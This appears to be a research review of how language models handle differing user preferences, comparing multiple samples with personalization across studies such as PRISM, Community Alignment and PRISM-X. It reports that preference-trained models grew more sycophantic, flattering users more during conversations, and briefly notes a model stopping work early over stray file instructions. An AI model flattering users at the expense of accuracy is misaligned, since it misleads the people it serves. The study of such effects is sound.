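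Developers may lose the predictability they have achieved when the model changes. On October 8, Google began automatically sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic warns that a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stops Claude Fable 5.1 from deliberating but does not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort and above. Developers who rely on such instructions have to test them again after each upgrade.

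### When the model lacks the context

If a first message contains only the request, the model can ask a question instead of using its default. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification when the user's answer could materially change the result.

The model should ask a question when the expected benefit of knowing the answer outweighs the user's trouble in answering it. If 60% of users want one thing and 40% want another, a question that reveals what the user wants raises the chance of a suitable answer from 60% to 100%. If 95% of users want the same thing, the question helps only the other 5%, and everyone else answers it unnecessarily. Questions are worth more before a long piece of work than before a dinner suggestion, because the benefit of knowing is greater.

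Even well-chosen questions have drawbacks. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra may stop where the user expected it to make reasonable assumptions and carry on, and gives developers instructions that make it act more independently. In an automated process where nobody is available to answer, the model has to guess, and everyone whose context is missing gets the same guess.

### When users cannot say what they want

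Asking the user a question also works only if they can answer it. Ziems and colleagues draw on the designer Donald Norman's idea of a "gulf of execution", the difficulty people have in working out how to get a system to do something. A person may know that a speech sounds wrong without being able to name the tone they want.

Some recent models take instructions more literally, which makes this harder. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 does not silently extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests the user did not make, and that Claude Opus 5 behaves the same way. The company says this makes the model more precise for developers with carefully tuned prompts. But a casual user who asks for a shorter first paragraph may have wanted the whole letter shortened.

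Gârbacea replies that systems can learn from what users say and from what they do, including the edits they make and the options they choose. She accepts that preferences shift with mood and situation, but argues that some, such as communication style, are fairly stable, and that a good system would treat stable and shifting preferences differently.

This reply falls short when a user has seen only one kind of answer. If a model always drafts formal speeches, it learns little from the user's edits about whether they would have liked a funny one. So even a model designed to fit each user closely needs some variety in its answers while it is learning about them, though that variety can be planned rather than random.

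### When the wording changes the answer

Answers can also depend on parts of the input that should not matter. Suppose a model always answers "What should I cook tonight?" with soup and "What's for dinner?" with curry. Its answer to each wording is stable, but two people with the same tastes get different suggestions because they happened to word the question differently. Similarly, a stable model could consistently give the tenants with the broken boiler opposite advice if they phrased their questions differently.

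Dierking and colleagues guarded against a similar effect in their experiments by presenting each multiple-choice question with its two options in both orders and averaging the results, so that a model's preference for the first option would not count as a view. OpenAI describes a related problem in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than earlier models, but it can also be more sensitive to text in files it can access, and an unclear line in one of them can make it stop work early. OpenAI strongly recommends that developers check these files for stray instructions, but gives no figure for how often they cause trouble.

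Developers can test whether wording changes the kind of answer a model gives by writing the same request in several ways. They can also train the model to answer all the versions alike, or have it restate each request in a standard form before answering. Varying the answers at random does not solve the problem, because the wording can still change the odds of each kind of answer.

None of these remedies determines which differences in wording are irrelevant. A short, misspelled message may come from someone in a hurry who would welcome a short answer, or from someone writing in a second language who needs a fuller one. A model trained to ignore such signs would treat the two alike and lose information that the second design depends on.

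## How much people's preferences differ and how much a model can learn of them

Both designs assume that people want different things from a model. People's recorded choices often conflict, but only some of the conflict reflects preferences that a model could learn and serve. Some of it is random variation, and a model that adapts to random variation will serve people worse.

### Four sources of disagreement

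Developers collect *preference data* by showing people several answers to a request and asking which is best, or how good each one is. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted examples of conflicting judgements by cause. Raters often disagreed about formatting, matters of taste and whether the model should have refused.

Two judgements can conflict for four reasons. First, people differ, as when one reader likes short answers and another likes long ones, whatever the subject. Second, a person's situation changes, so the same reader may want three lines on a phone in a shop and three pages at a desk. Third, tasks differ. Gârbacea notes that people may want brevity in a summary and elaboration in creative writing. Fourth, choices are noisy, so the same person comparing the same answers in the same situation may choose differently on another try.

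Preferences vary with the person, the situation and the task, and context can give a model evidence about each. A profile can record a lasting taste, a conversation can reveal that the user is in a shop, and the request usually shows what the task is. Noise is the variation that remains when all three stay the same, so no description of the user can predict it. A model that mistakes noise for a preference might stop giving a user lists because of one careless click.

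To measure noise in people's preferences, researchers have to ask the same person the same question twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

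These figures imply a limit on how accurately a model can predict people's choices, however much context it has. Suppose a person picks the answer they lean towards with probability q each time. Two independent choices then match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 68% when q is 80%. Even a model with perfect information about the person's leanings would predict only 80% of single choices correctly. If people lean more strongly on some pairs than on others, the limit is somewhere between 68% and 80%. It could be higher if some people's circumstances changed over the three days, because context could then explain part of the inconsistency. The estimate is rough because it comes from only ten people.

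Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some recorded choices express no preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, and give different answers months later. Others form a preference on the spot, so the wording or order of the options can sway them. In tests on two datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would mostly cancel out in an average, so the inconsistent raters probably leaned in one direction.

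Raters can disagree consistently because they interpret a question differently, even if they want the same answers. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and they will keep disagreeing until someone clarifies the question. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. The disagreement over "helpful" is systematic, but a developer who gave these raters different models might only be compensating for an unclear question.

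### PRISM

Most early preference datasets did not record who had made each choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries to a detailed profile of each person. In late 2023, participants described themselves and said how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

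People largely agreed that answers should be factual, well written and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

The models' ranking also depended on who rated them and what the conversation was about. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial topics but poorly in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because different random groups of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings.

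No model in PRISM suited a majority of people. In the US sample, the model chosen most often had a 45% chance of winning against three others picked at random, compared with 25% by pure chance. The other 55% may not reflect lasting preferences for other models, because PRISM has only one rater for each prompt and a median of six conversations per person. This makes it hard to tell whether a choice came from the person, the task or noise.

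### People vary more than the models' answers

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the range of people's preferences with the range of answers that models give. The team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing.

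Each prompt came with four answers. One was a default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers chose the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. Most of these sets used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression (an emphasis on personal autonomy).

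The researchers gave each choice a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on its dimension, with 0.5 for the balanced answer, and averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, the averages clustered around the balanced point, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values.

Part of that spread is noise, because each person's score on a dimension is based on about seven choices if the prompts divide evenly. Even if people picked at random among the three selected answers, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. But noise cannot explain the gap between people and models, because the models' scores were well away from where people's scores clustered.

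The researchers asked 21 models the same questions and had GPT-4o classify the answers. GPT-4o classified the answers written for the survey with 80–91% accuracy. In English, nearly all model scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner, even at a temperature of 1. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

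The comparison is slightly uneven because people chose from a list designed to offer contrasts, while the models wrote freely. Someone who picks a religious answer when they see one may never have thought to ask for it. But if a model never produces such an answer, that person can't choose it.

### Why near-identical answers teach nothing

Suppose someone writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would welcome an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. A developer has to show users both kinds of answer to learn who prefers which.

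The mathematics of preference learning explains why. Let v measure how religious an answer is, and w how much a particular user wants that quality, with a negative w for someone who dislikes it. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the standard model gives the probability that the user chooses answer A over answer B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w × (v(A) − v(B))))

If both answers are equally secular, v(A) − v(B) is zero and the probability is one half, whatever w is. A devout user and an atheist therefore produce the same data. More raters or better profiles would not help, because none of the choices depends on w.

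When a model strongly favours one kind of answer, independent sampling rarely produces a contrasting one. If the model gives a religious answer 1% of the time, about 96% of sets of four answers will contain no religious answer. Zhang and colleagues found that on average only 15% of sets of four contained a traditional answer and 30% a survival-oriented one. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 did not steadily improve these rates, because answers can vary more in wording without varying more in the values they express.

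### Negatively correlated sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose *negatively correlated sampling*, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely. Their version needs only a prompt. They send a single model the user's request with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and ask it to mark where each response begins. After the first answer, the model writes each new one with the earlier answers and the instruction to be diverse in its context, so it is less likely to repeat a kind of answer it has already given. The developer then splits the text into separate answers and asks a person to choose one.

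The variety here comes from input sensitivity, because each answer depends on the ones before it. A model whose answers hardly vary when generated separately can still produce a varied set. The instruction names no particular values, but the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%.

To test whether this helps models learn, the researchers built three datasets from the PRISM prompts. The first contained independent samples from a single Llama model, the second contained the original answers from 21 models, and the third contained negatively correlated answers from a single Llama model. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers while playing a user who always wanted one of the four values. The researchers then trained Llama models on these choices.

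The measure of success was *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer closer to the chosen value than the original model's answer. Win rates stayed close to chance after fine-tuning on either independently sampled dataset, but rose to around 70–90% after fine-tuning on negatively correlated answers. One model prompted for variety therefore provided more useful training data than 21 models sampled independently.

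The same judge supplied the choices and graded the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a known value from varied answers, but not that real users were happier. The method also depends on which differences the prompt requests. Four answers that express different values might all be the same length, and the model could not learn from them that a user wants shorter ones.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the first message of each conversation, people saw three negatively correlated answers and one default answer. The median person completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so researchers have more data for finding each person's lasting tastes. At least ten people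 judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can also compare people on the same task. Raters explained 44% of their choices in writing.

The second design therefore needs varied answers during training, even if the finished model gives each user nearly the same answer every time. These answers can come from other models or from human writers. But in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, those attempts must include the answers that some users want. Otherwise training cannot reward those answers, and the model cannot learn when to give them.

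### Twenty-five opinions on each answer

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied how much people disagree about answers to open-ended requests. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, has also been used to measure how similar different models' answers are. For the human ratings, they used 50 requests that have no single correct answer. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of answers, for a total of 31,250 judgements.

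Raters often disagreed. The researchers measured how evenly the votes on each pair of answers were spread across the options, and most pairs were closer to an even split than to unanimity. For some pairs, nearly equal numbers chose each option. To rank pairs by disagreement, the researchers added half of the ties to the votes for the more popular answer, divided by the total number of votes, and subtracted the result from one. If 13 people prefer the first answer, eight prefer the second and four call it a tie, disagreement is 1 − (13 + 2)/25, or 40%.

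An even split, such as thirteen votes to twelve, could come, for example, from people with firm and opposite tastes or from people who would each toss a coin. More raters would give a better estimate of the split, but only further judgements from the same people would show which explanation is right.

Jiang and colleagues then compared the ratings with scores from reward models, which predict human ratings during training, and from language models that act as judges. They also measured the probability that 56 language models assigned to each answer. All three kinds of score followed the average human rating less closely both when people disagreed and when the answers were similar in quality.

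Some of this drop would occur even with a perfect judge. If people rate ten answers almost equally, small errors in the averages can change the answers' order, which lowers the correlation. A single score, however accurate, also cannot show that people disagree. An answer that everyone rates 3 has the same average as one that half rate 1 and half rate 5, but only the second calls for a model that can distinguish between users.

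### One person on different occasions

A profile of someone's lasting traits will often mislead if their wishes change a great deal between situations. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) estimated how much people vary between situations, using 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users. Each user contributed three posts, each from a forum on a different topic. GPT-4o then filled in psychological questionnaires as if it were the author, producing 26 scores for personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk.

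The researchers found that about 26% of the variation in scores came from differences between users and 74% from differences among the same user's posts. They concluded that people's current state matters more than their lasting traits.

The 74% includes noise, though, and the method makes even the 26% hard to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that chance differences between users' averages inflate the share between people. If users had no lasting differences, the variance of their three-post averages would still be a third of the variance of single posts. Unless the estimate corrects for this, the apparent share between people would then be (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25%. The shares for the 26 scores ranged from 25% to 31%, so most of them could have arisen without any lasting differences.

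Harry and colleagues argue that noise is not the main explanation. Posts in a forum about suicide scored higher on neuroticism and lower on competence, as psychologists would expect, and two ways of extracting features from the text gave similar shares. However, the two methods' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. Forums clearly affect how people write, but the study doesn't establish how much, and it didn't measure which answers people would prefer from an AI.

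Harry and colleagues also tested whether models respond to a user's state. They put 127 questions to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, asking each question without a user profile and with each of six profiles, such as a distressed user seeking reassurance and a driven user focused on action. Adding any profile changed the answers, but the answers differed little from one profile to another. They call the models "state-blind". The models are now old, and the measure compared overall meaning, so it could miss a gentler tone.

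Reward models did respond to the profiles, but in conflicting ways. For the same answers, adding a distressed user's profile raised ArmoRM's scores by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered Skywork's by 1.12. A reward model for personalization needs scores that depend on the user, since the same answer can suit one user and not another, though Harry and colleagues argue that the scores should not depend on the user at all. But the conflict between the two models is a problem, because a developer's choice of reward model could determine how an assistant treats distressed users.

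In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) distinguish how most people respond to a situation from how a particular person does. Most people under time pressure may want shorter answers, but one may also want reassurance while another finds it irritating. Harry and Feng prove, under two assumptions, that a simulation built on fixed profiles cannot reproduce these individual differences in response. A model would have to learn how each user reacts to deadlines by observing that user both with and without one.

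### What predicts a person's choice

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, 2026) used PRISM to test how much different kinds of information about a person help predict which of two answers that person will rate higher. They started with a pooled model that used the features of each answer and which model wrote it, but no information about the rater. It ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. They then added information about the rater and tested the result on held-out conversations.

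| Information added to the pooled model | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Stated priorities, matched to features of the answer | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Stated priorities, matched to each model's reputation among other raters | +0.02 | −0.11 to +0.17 |
| Taste for particular models, from past ratings | +0.13 | −0.04 to +0.30 |
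| Written feedback from the person's other conversations | +0.13 | +0.02 to +0.24 |

Nothing about the person helped much. By contrast, a better pooled model, still with no personal information, gained 1.11 points.

Demographics made predictions worse. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) points out that group averages can hide opposite views within a group. If half of religious people love an answer and half hate it, knowing that someone is religious doesn't help a model decide whether to give them that answer.

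People's stated priorities were related to their behaviour, but too weakly to predict single choices. People who cared more about an attribute, such as creativity, tended to give higher ratings to models that other participants found strong on it. The survey did not ask about length, the feature most strongly associated with ratings, but written comments provided some information about it. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. A request for "shorter answers" was therefore more useful to a model than a high score for "helpfulness". *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up some of the same participants after two years, which makes it possible to test whether stated preferences last.

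Chen and colleagues found that people's tastes differ in lasting ways. On average, a longer answer raised ratings by 0.23 on their standardised scale, and this effect had a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the effect follows a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers. But when the researchers estimated each person's tastes separately from each half of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations with lasting differences of the size they had found gave similarly low correlations, so six conversations are too few to find out what one person likes.

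Other studies report modest gains from using a person's past choices. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a language model predicted one person's ratings after seeing eight earlier judgements. It scored 0.50 on harmlessness and 0.53 on helpfulness when the examples came from that person, compared with 0.46 and 0.48 when they came from others. But on a subset of items, always guessing the person's most common rating worked slightly better for harmlessness and clearly worse for helpfulness. The model may therefore have partly learned how strict a rater was, which does not help it choose between answers.

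A fairer test uses only cases where people disagree, since knowing the user doesn't help predict a choice that everyone makes. *TasteRoute* (2026) reports such a test for generated video, using pairs of videos on which two people made opposite choices. A generic predictor gives both people the same answer, so it is right exactly half the time. A predictor that used each person's past choices was right 55.2% of the time.

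The low figures from PRISM may also be due as much to the answers as to the people. Zhang and colleagues showed that PRISM's answers hardly differ on the two dimensions of values they studied, so knowing a person's values could not help much in predicting which answer that person would choose. The PRISM researchers also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so preferences about length could matter less. Repeating Chen and colleagues' test on Community Alignment, which has varied answers and longer histories, would show how much of the low predictability is due to the data and how much to the people themselves.

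## Whether several samples or knowledge of the user serves people better

When a person's preferences are unknown, a model can offer several answers to choose from, or gather information about the person and give one answer tailored to them. Which works better depends on how often the tailored answer is right, how much the several answers differ, and how many the person is willing to read.

### One sample, one guess or a choice

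In the earlier population, where 60% want answer A and 40% want answer B, always answering A satisfies 60% of users, while giving each user one answer sampled in those proportions satisfies only 52%.

Proportional sampling has the same weakness with any set of options. Write pᵢ for the share of people who want option i. One proportional sample gives each of them what they want with probability pᵢ, so the share of all users it satisfies is

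Σ pᵢ²

Each term, pᵢ × pᵢ, is at most pᵢ times the largest share. The shares add up to one, so the whole sum is at most the largest share, which is the share of users that the most common answer satisfies. One proportional sample therefore never beats the most common answer, and it ties only if every option that anyone wants is equally popular.

A model that guesses each user's preference correctly with probability a satisfies a share a of users. If users split 60/40 between two answers, guessing beats always giving the more popular answer only if a is above 60%. A model that weighed its evidence properly would ignore any user profile less reliable than that and give the more popular answer. Guessing can be less accurate and still help where tastes are more divided. If the most popular of many dinners is the favourite of only 20% of people, guessing correctly 30% of the time is an improvement.

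The comparison changes if the user can choose among several samples. With k independent proportional samples, a user who wants A goes without only if all k answers are B, which happens with probability 0.4ᵏ. A user who wants B goes without with probability 0.6ᵏ. The share of users who find what they want is

0.6 × (1 − 0.4ᵏ) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6ᵏ)

| What the model does | Users satisfied |
|---|---|
| Always answers A | 60% |
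| Gives one proportional sample | 52% |
| Guesses from a profile that is right 80% of the time | 80% |
| Offers two proportional samples | 76% |
| Offers three proportional samples | 87.5% |
| Offers four proportional samples | 93% |

Letting users choose between two samples therefore satisfies as many of them as a single guess that is right 76% of the time. But this assumes that the model's answers vary as much as users' preferences do. If the model answers A 95% of the time, two samples satisfy only 64% of users and three satisfy 66%.

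Independent samples also often repeat an answer. In the 60/40 population, 52% of pairs contain the same answer twice, whereas a model that always offered one A and one B would satisfy everyone with two answers. Avoiding repeats also helps a user who sees one answer at a time and keeps asking until one suits. With independent proportional samples, that user needs two answers on average. If the model gives A first and B only after the user rejects A, the average falls to 1.4.

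Comparing samples also takes effort, especially when they are long. A user can compare three dinner ideas in seconds, but comparing three drafts of a report may take longer than correcting one. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) notes that picking a favourite from a pool of answers becomes impractical as the pool grows. Its method, UserAlign, asks the user to compare two answers at a time and uses the choices to find a good one in the pool. Its win rates stayed high with pools of 1,000 answers, far more than anyone would read. UserAlign draws on both designs because it needs varied answers to choose from and learns about the user from the comparisons.

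### When knowing the user can help

A 60/40 split in people's choices is not enough to work out how much a model could gain from information about each person. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) gives a formula for this gain. Suppose a user prefers answer A to answer B with probability z, which may differ between users. A model that treats everyone alike does best by always giving the answer that is more popular on average. A model given each user's z instead chooses the answer that user is more likely to prefer. The paper proves that this second policy is never worse, since it could always give the same answer as the first.

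The size of the gain depends on why choices differ. These three populations all choose A 60% of the time:

| Population | Same answer for everyone | Best answer for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 60% always prefer A and 40% always prefer B | 60% | 100% |
| Half prefer A with probability 0.9, half with probability 0.3 | 60% | 80% |
| Everyone prefers A with probability 0.6 | 60% | 60% |

In the last population, people's choices conflict only because of noise, so even a perfect profile is useless. The theorem also assumes the model is given z. A real system has to estimate z, and it can do worse than the default if it acts on bad estimates.

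### Estimating tastes from 128,317 votes

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used one scale to compare several samples, several models and knowledge of the user. They started with 128,317 votes from Arena, a website where people type a request and see answers from two unnamed models. Voters can prefer either answer, declare a tie or reject both. The votes were on English conversations from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025, and covered 105 models.

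The researchers used about 90% of the votes to fit a statistical model of how people choose. The model gives each answer a score, or utility, for a given user and request. The score combines the answer's accuracy, judged by another language model, with thirteen features of its style, such as length, tables, links, emoji and hedging. It also accounts for differences between the models that wrote the answers. The weight on each feature can vary with the user and the request, and a random term covers everything else. The difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that the user picks one over the other. An answer that scores one unit higher has a 73% chance of being picked.

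Accuracy mattered most, mainly because people avoided bad answers. For a user with average tastes, an answer scoring 7 out of 10 for accuracy beat an otherwise identical one scoring 3 in 73% of comparisons, but a 10 beat a 7 in only 57%. People often had opposite tastes in style. An answer with a table won 54% of the time for a user with average tastes, yet 42% of people preferred the version without one. An estimated 46% disliked emoji, and about 9% preferred shorter answers.

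The analysis treats each vote separately, so it estimates how tastes vary across the population but not what any real voter likes. To test different ways of serving people, Fradkin and colleagues drew 1,000 simulated users from the estimated range of tastes. They collected answers from ten models to 4,916 Arena requests and calculated how each simulated user would score the answers.

### Samples, models and instructions compared

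The baseline was a single answer from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average score of the ten models. Each win rate below is the predicted probability that a user would prefer the alternative to that answer. A program picks the best answer from each set, using either the average user's tastes or the particular user's.

| What the user receives | Chosen for the average user | Chosen for this user |
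|---|---|---|
| Best of two Gemini samples | 53% | 55% |
| Best of three Gemini samples | 54% | 57% |
| Best of five Gemini samples | 55% | 58% |
| Best of ten Gemini samples | 56% | 61% |
| Best of ten models' answers | 54% | 65% |
| One Gemini answer, with the user's tastes in the prompt | – | 68% |
| One answer from a model chosen in advance, with the user's tastes in the prompt | – | 72% |
| Best of six models' answers, with and without the user's tastes in the prompt | – | 77% |

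The researchers put a user's tastes in the prompt by turning the strongest ones into up to four plain instructions, such as keeping the answer short or leaving out emoji. They tested this with 100 simulated users and 100 requests. On the same smaller set, choosing among ten models' answers for a known user again won 65% of the time.

A single answer written to the user's tastes therefore did better than the best of ten samples written without them, using a fraction of the computation. The improvement came from matching the answer to the user. When Fradkin and colleagues scored the same steered answers by the average user's tastes, the answers won only 49% of the time against fresh answers written without instructions. Scored by another user's tastes, they were on average very slightly worse.

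Knowing the user also changed which model was best. If each simulated user had to use one model for every request, 53% would do best with a model other than Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the program could choose a different model for each request, it picked models that scored lower than Gemini on standard benchmarks, and users were still better off.

Choosing a model before it had written anything was much harder. A program given only the request won 50% of the time, no better than the baseline. One reason is that a model's answers to the same request vary. The researchers had nine models answer 497 requests five times each at a temperature of 0.7. For an average user, the value of one model's answers to the same request had a standard deviation of 0.56 units, slightly more than the 0.54 units for the advantage that a model has on particular requests. Only a program that chooses after the answers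 are written can take advantage of an unusually good answer.

### Why extra samples are worth more to someone who knows the user

When choosing from the same ten Gemini samples, a program with information about the user gained 0.55 units over the baseline, while one with information only about the average user gained 0.32. Both can avoid inaccurate answers. But when some people like a feature and others dislike it, their tastes largely cancel out in the average, which leaves the second program little basis for choosing between answers with and without that feature.

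Adding a table, for example, is worth an estimated 0.16 units to the average user, with a standard deviation of 0.78 across users. Suppose two samples are identical except that one has a table. A program that has only the average preference serves the table to everyone, and users gain 0.16 units on average over an answer without one. A program that has each user's preference serves the table only to people who like it. If tastes follow a bell curve, as Fradkin and colleagues assume, the average gain from the same two samples rises to about 0.40 units, two and a half times as much.

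The same reasoning explains why using ten different models helped only when the program knew the user. The other models brought different styles, but their answers were worse on average than Gemini's. The best of the ten models' answers beat the best of ten Gemini samples 48% of the time when the program chose for the average user, and 55% when it knew the user. Output diversity and input sensitivity therefore complement each other here, because the program needs varied answers to choose from and information about the user to choose well.

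### How far to trust the simulated users

Fradkin and colleagues collected no new human votes. They took users' tastes from their statistical model, based the instructions on those tastes, and scored the results with the same model. Gemini largely followed the instructions without becoming less accurate, but this doesn't show whether a real person would like the answers.

The clearest weak point in the result for steering is its reliance on links, which supplied 42% of the gain. The statistical model gives credit for a link whether or not it works. If links were worth half as much, steering Gemini and choosing among ten models would each win 65% of the time. If links were worth nothing, steering would win 61% of the time and choosing among models 64%, while combining the two would still win 71%.

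The comparison also assumes that each person's preferences are stable. The researchers could not follow voters over time, so a person who wanted a table on Monday and plain text on Tuesday would look like two people with different preferences. If much of the variation comes from individuals changing what they want, a user profile would help less than the results suggest.

A system also has to learn a user's tastes before it can act on them. In a simulation, ten choices between pairs of answers closed 29% of the gap between picking answers for the average user and picking them for a user whose tastes are known. Forty choices closed 58% of the gap and brought the win rate to 60%. Instructions based on forty choices gave 63% of the gain that came from instructions based on the user's true tastes. The simulated users' tastes never changed, so real people might need to make more choices.

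However, the results probably understate the value of letting people choose for themselves. The program that picks among ten samples has no access to the random term in the statistical model. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of this randomness may reflect real preferences they did not measure, and a person reading the answers would act on those too. If someone ranked answers with perfect consistency, their favourite of ten independent samples would beat an eleventh 91% of the time, because each of the eleven would be equally likely to be the best, and their favourite of three would beat a fourth 75% of the time.

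People are not that consistent. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices, so the value of choosing among ten samples probably lies between 61% and 91%. The 68% for a single answer written to the user's tastes falls within that range, so we can't tell whether such an answer would beat a real choice among several samples.

### Real users, two years later

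For *PRISM-X*, which appeared in May 2026, researchers tested personalization on the people it was meant to serve. In September 2025, they brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had taken part in the original PRISM study in 2023. Each person compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The original model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with no further training.
- The pooled model was the same Llama after training on the ratings of all PRISM participants, without information about who gave each rating.
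- The individual model learned from the same ratings and also knew which participant had given each one.
- The prompted model had no further training but received a written description of the user.

Training the individual model produced ten "soft tokens" for each person. These are lists of numbers placed before the request, and they affect the answer much as words in a prompt would. Each person's soft tokens are a blend of ten shared sets, so the system only has to learn how much of each set to use for that person. When it has little data about someone, it can draw on what many people have in common.

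The prompted model came in four versions. Some participants got Llama 8B and others got Llama 70B. The shorter description of the person contained only demographic facts. The longer one added the person's own statement of how an AI should behave and a profile that GPT-4o had written from their 2023 conversations.

Participants talked about four subjects: anything they liked, their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing. For each subject, they wrote an opening message, saw one answer from each of the four models and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them.

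| Model | First choice after one answer | Rating compared with the original model, out of 100 | Average length of first answer, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 |
| Original | 22.0% | – | 306 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 |

If the models had been equally good, each would have been the first choice about 25% of the time. Both trained models beat the original, including on emotional wellbeing, which was not a subject of the 2023 conversations. People also said they would pay $0.43 a week more for the individual model than for the original, and $0.33 more for the pooled one, although no money was at stake.

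Knowing who gave each rating added little. The individual model scored 1.5 points higher than the pooled one and ranked above it in an estimated 51% of direct comparisons. Training on everyone's ratings together therefore produced about three quarters of the individual model's improvement over the original. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, knowing the user accounted for 69% of the gain from choosing among ten models.

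The two figures measure different things. The simulated program was given each user's exact tastes, while the PRISM system had to infer them from a handful of conversations. Nearly everyone would also welcome some improvements to the original Llama. And a pooled model can learn some personal differences from the requests themselves. If people who ask about religion tend to like a certain style, the model can learn to use that style for religious questions without any information about who is asking. The researchers suggest that returning participants may have raised the same subjects as before, which would make the pooled model fit them better than it would fit strangers.

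### Longer answers and more flattery

People liked longer answers. An extra 100 characters in the first answer multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. Adjusting for length lowered the individual model's odds of being the first choice, relative to the original model's, from 1.46 to 1.14, and the pooled model's from 1.31 to 1.02. It raised the prompted model's from 0.80 to 0.98. Length therefore explains nearly all of the difference in first choices between the pooled, prompted and original models, but only part of the individual model's lead.

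The gains are still real, since someone who finds a model's answers too short is better off with longer ones. But a developer could get much of this benefit by asking every model for a little more detail, without ratings or profiles.

Training on preferences also increased *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. GPT-5.4 graded the conversations from 1 to 10. The two trained models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on behaving like a friend rather than a tool, and 0.46 higher on giving specific advice rather than platitudes.

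Among answers of equal length, participants' ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point an answer scored for specificity, 2.2 points higher for each point for sycophancy, and 1.1 points higher for each point for friend-like behaviour. Sycophancy also built up during conversations with the trained models. When a model flattered the user, the user became slightly more agreeable in the next message, and the model then flattered more.

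Sycophancy also rose under pooled training, so the problem is not unique to personalization. It affects what we can conclude from either study, because both measure what people prefer when they read an answer. For example, a person may prefer an answer that praises their business plan but be worse off a year later because of it.

### Whether preferences last, and how people want systems to learn them

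*PRISM-X* also offers some evidence on whether a profile stays useful. Participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Nearly half edited the text when invited to, mostly in small ways. Over the same period, the share who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalized guidance, which rose from 42% to 50% of participants.

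This only partly supports the assumption that tastes last. People may readily agree with their own earlier statement when they see it again, especially if they asked for something as general as honesty or politeness. The result does not show that someone who wants a table or a short answer one day will want the same on another day.

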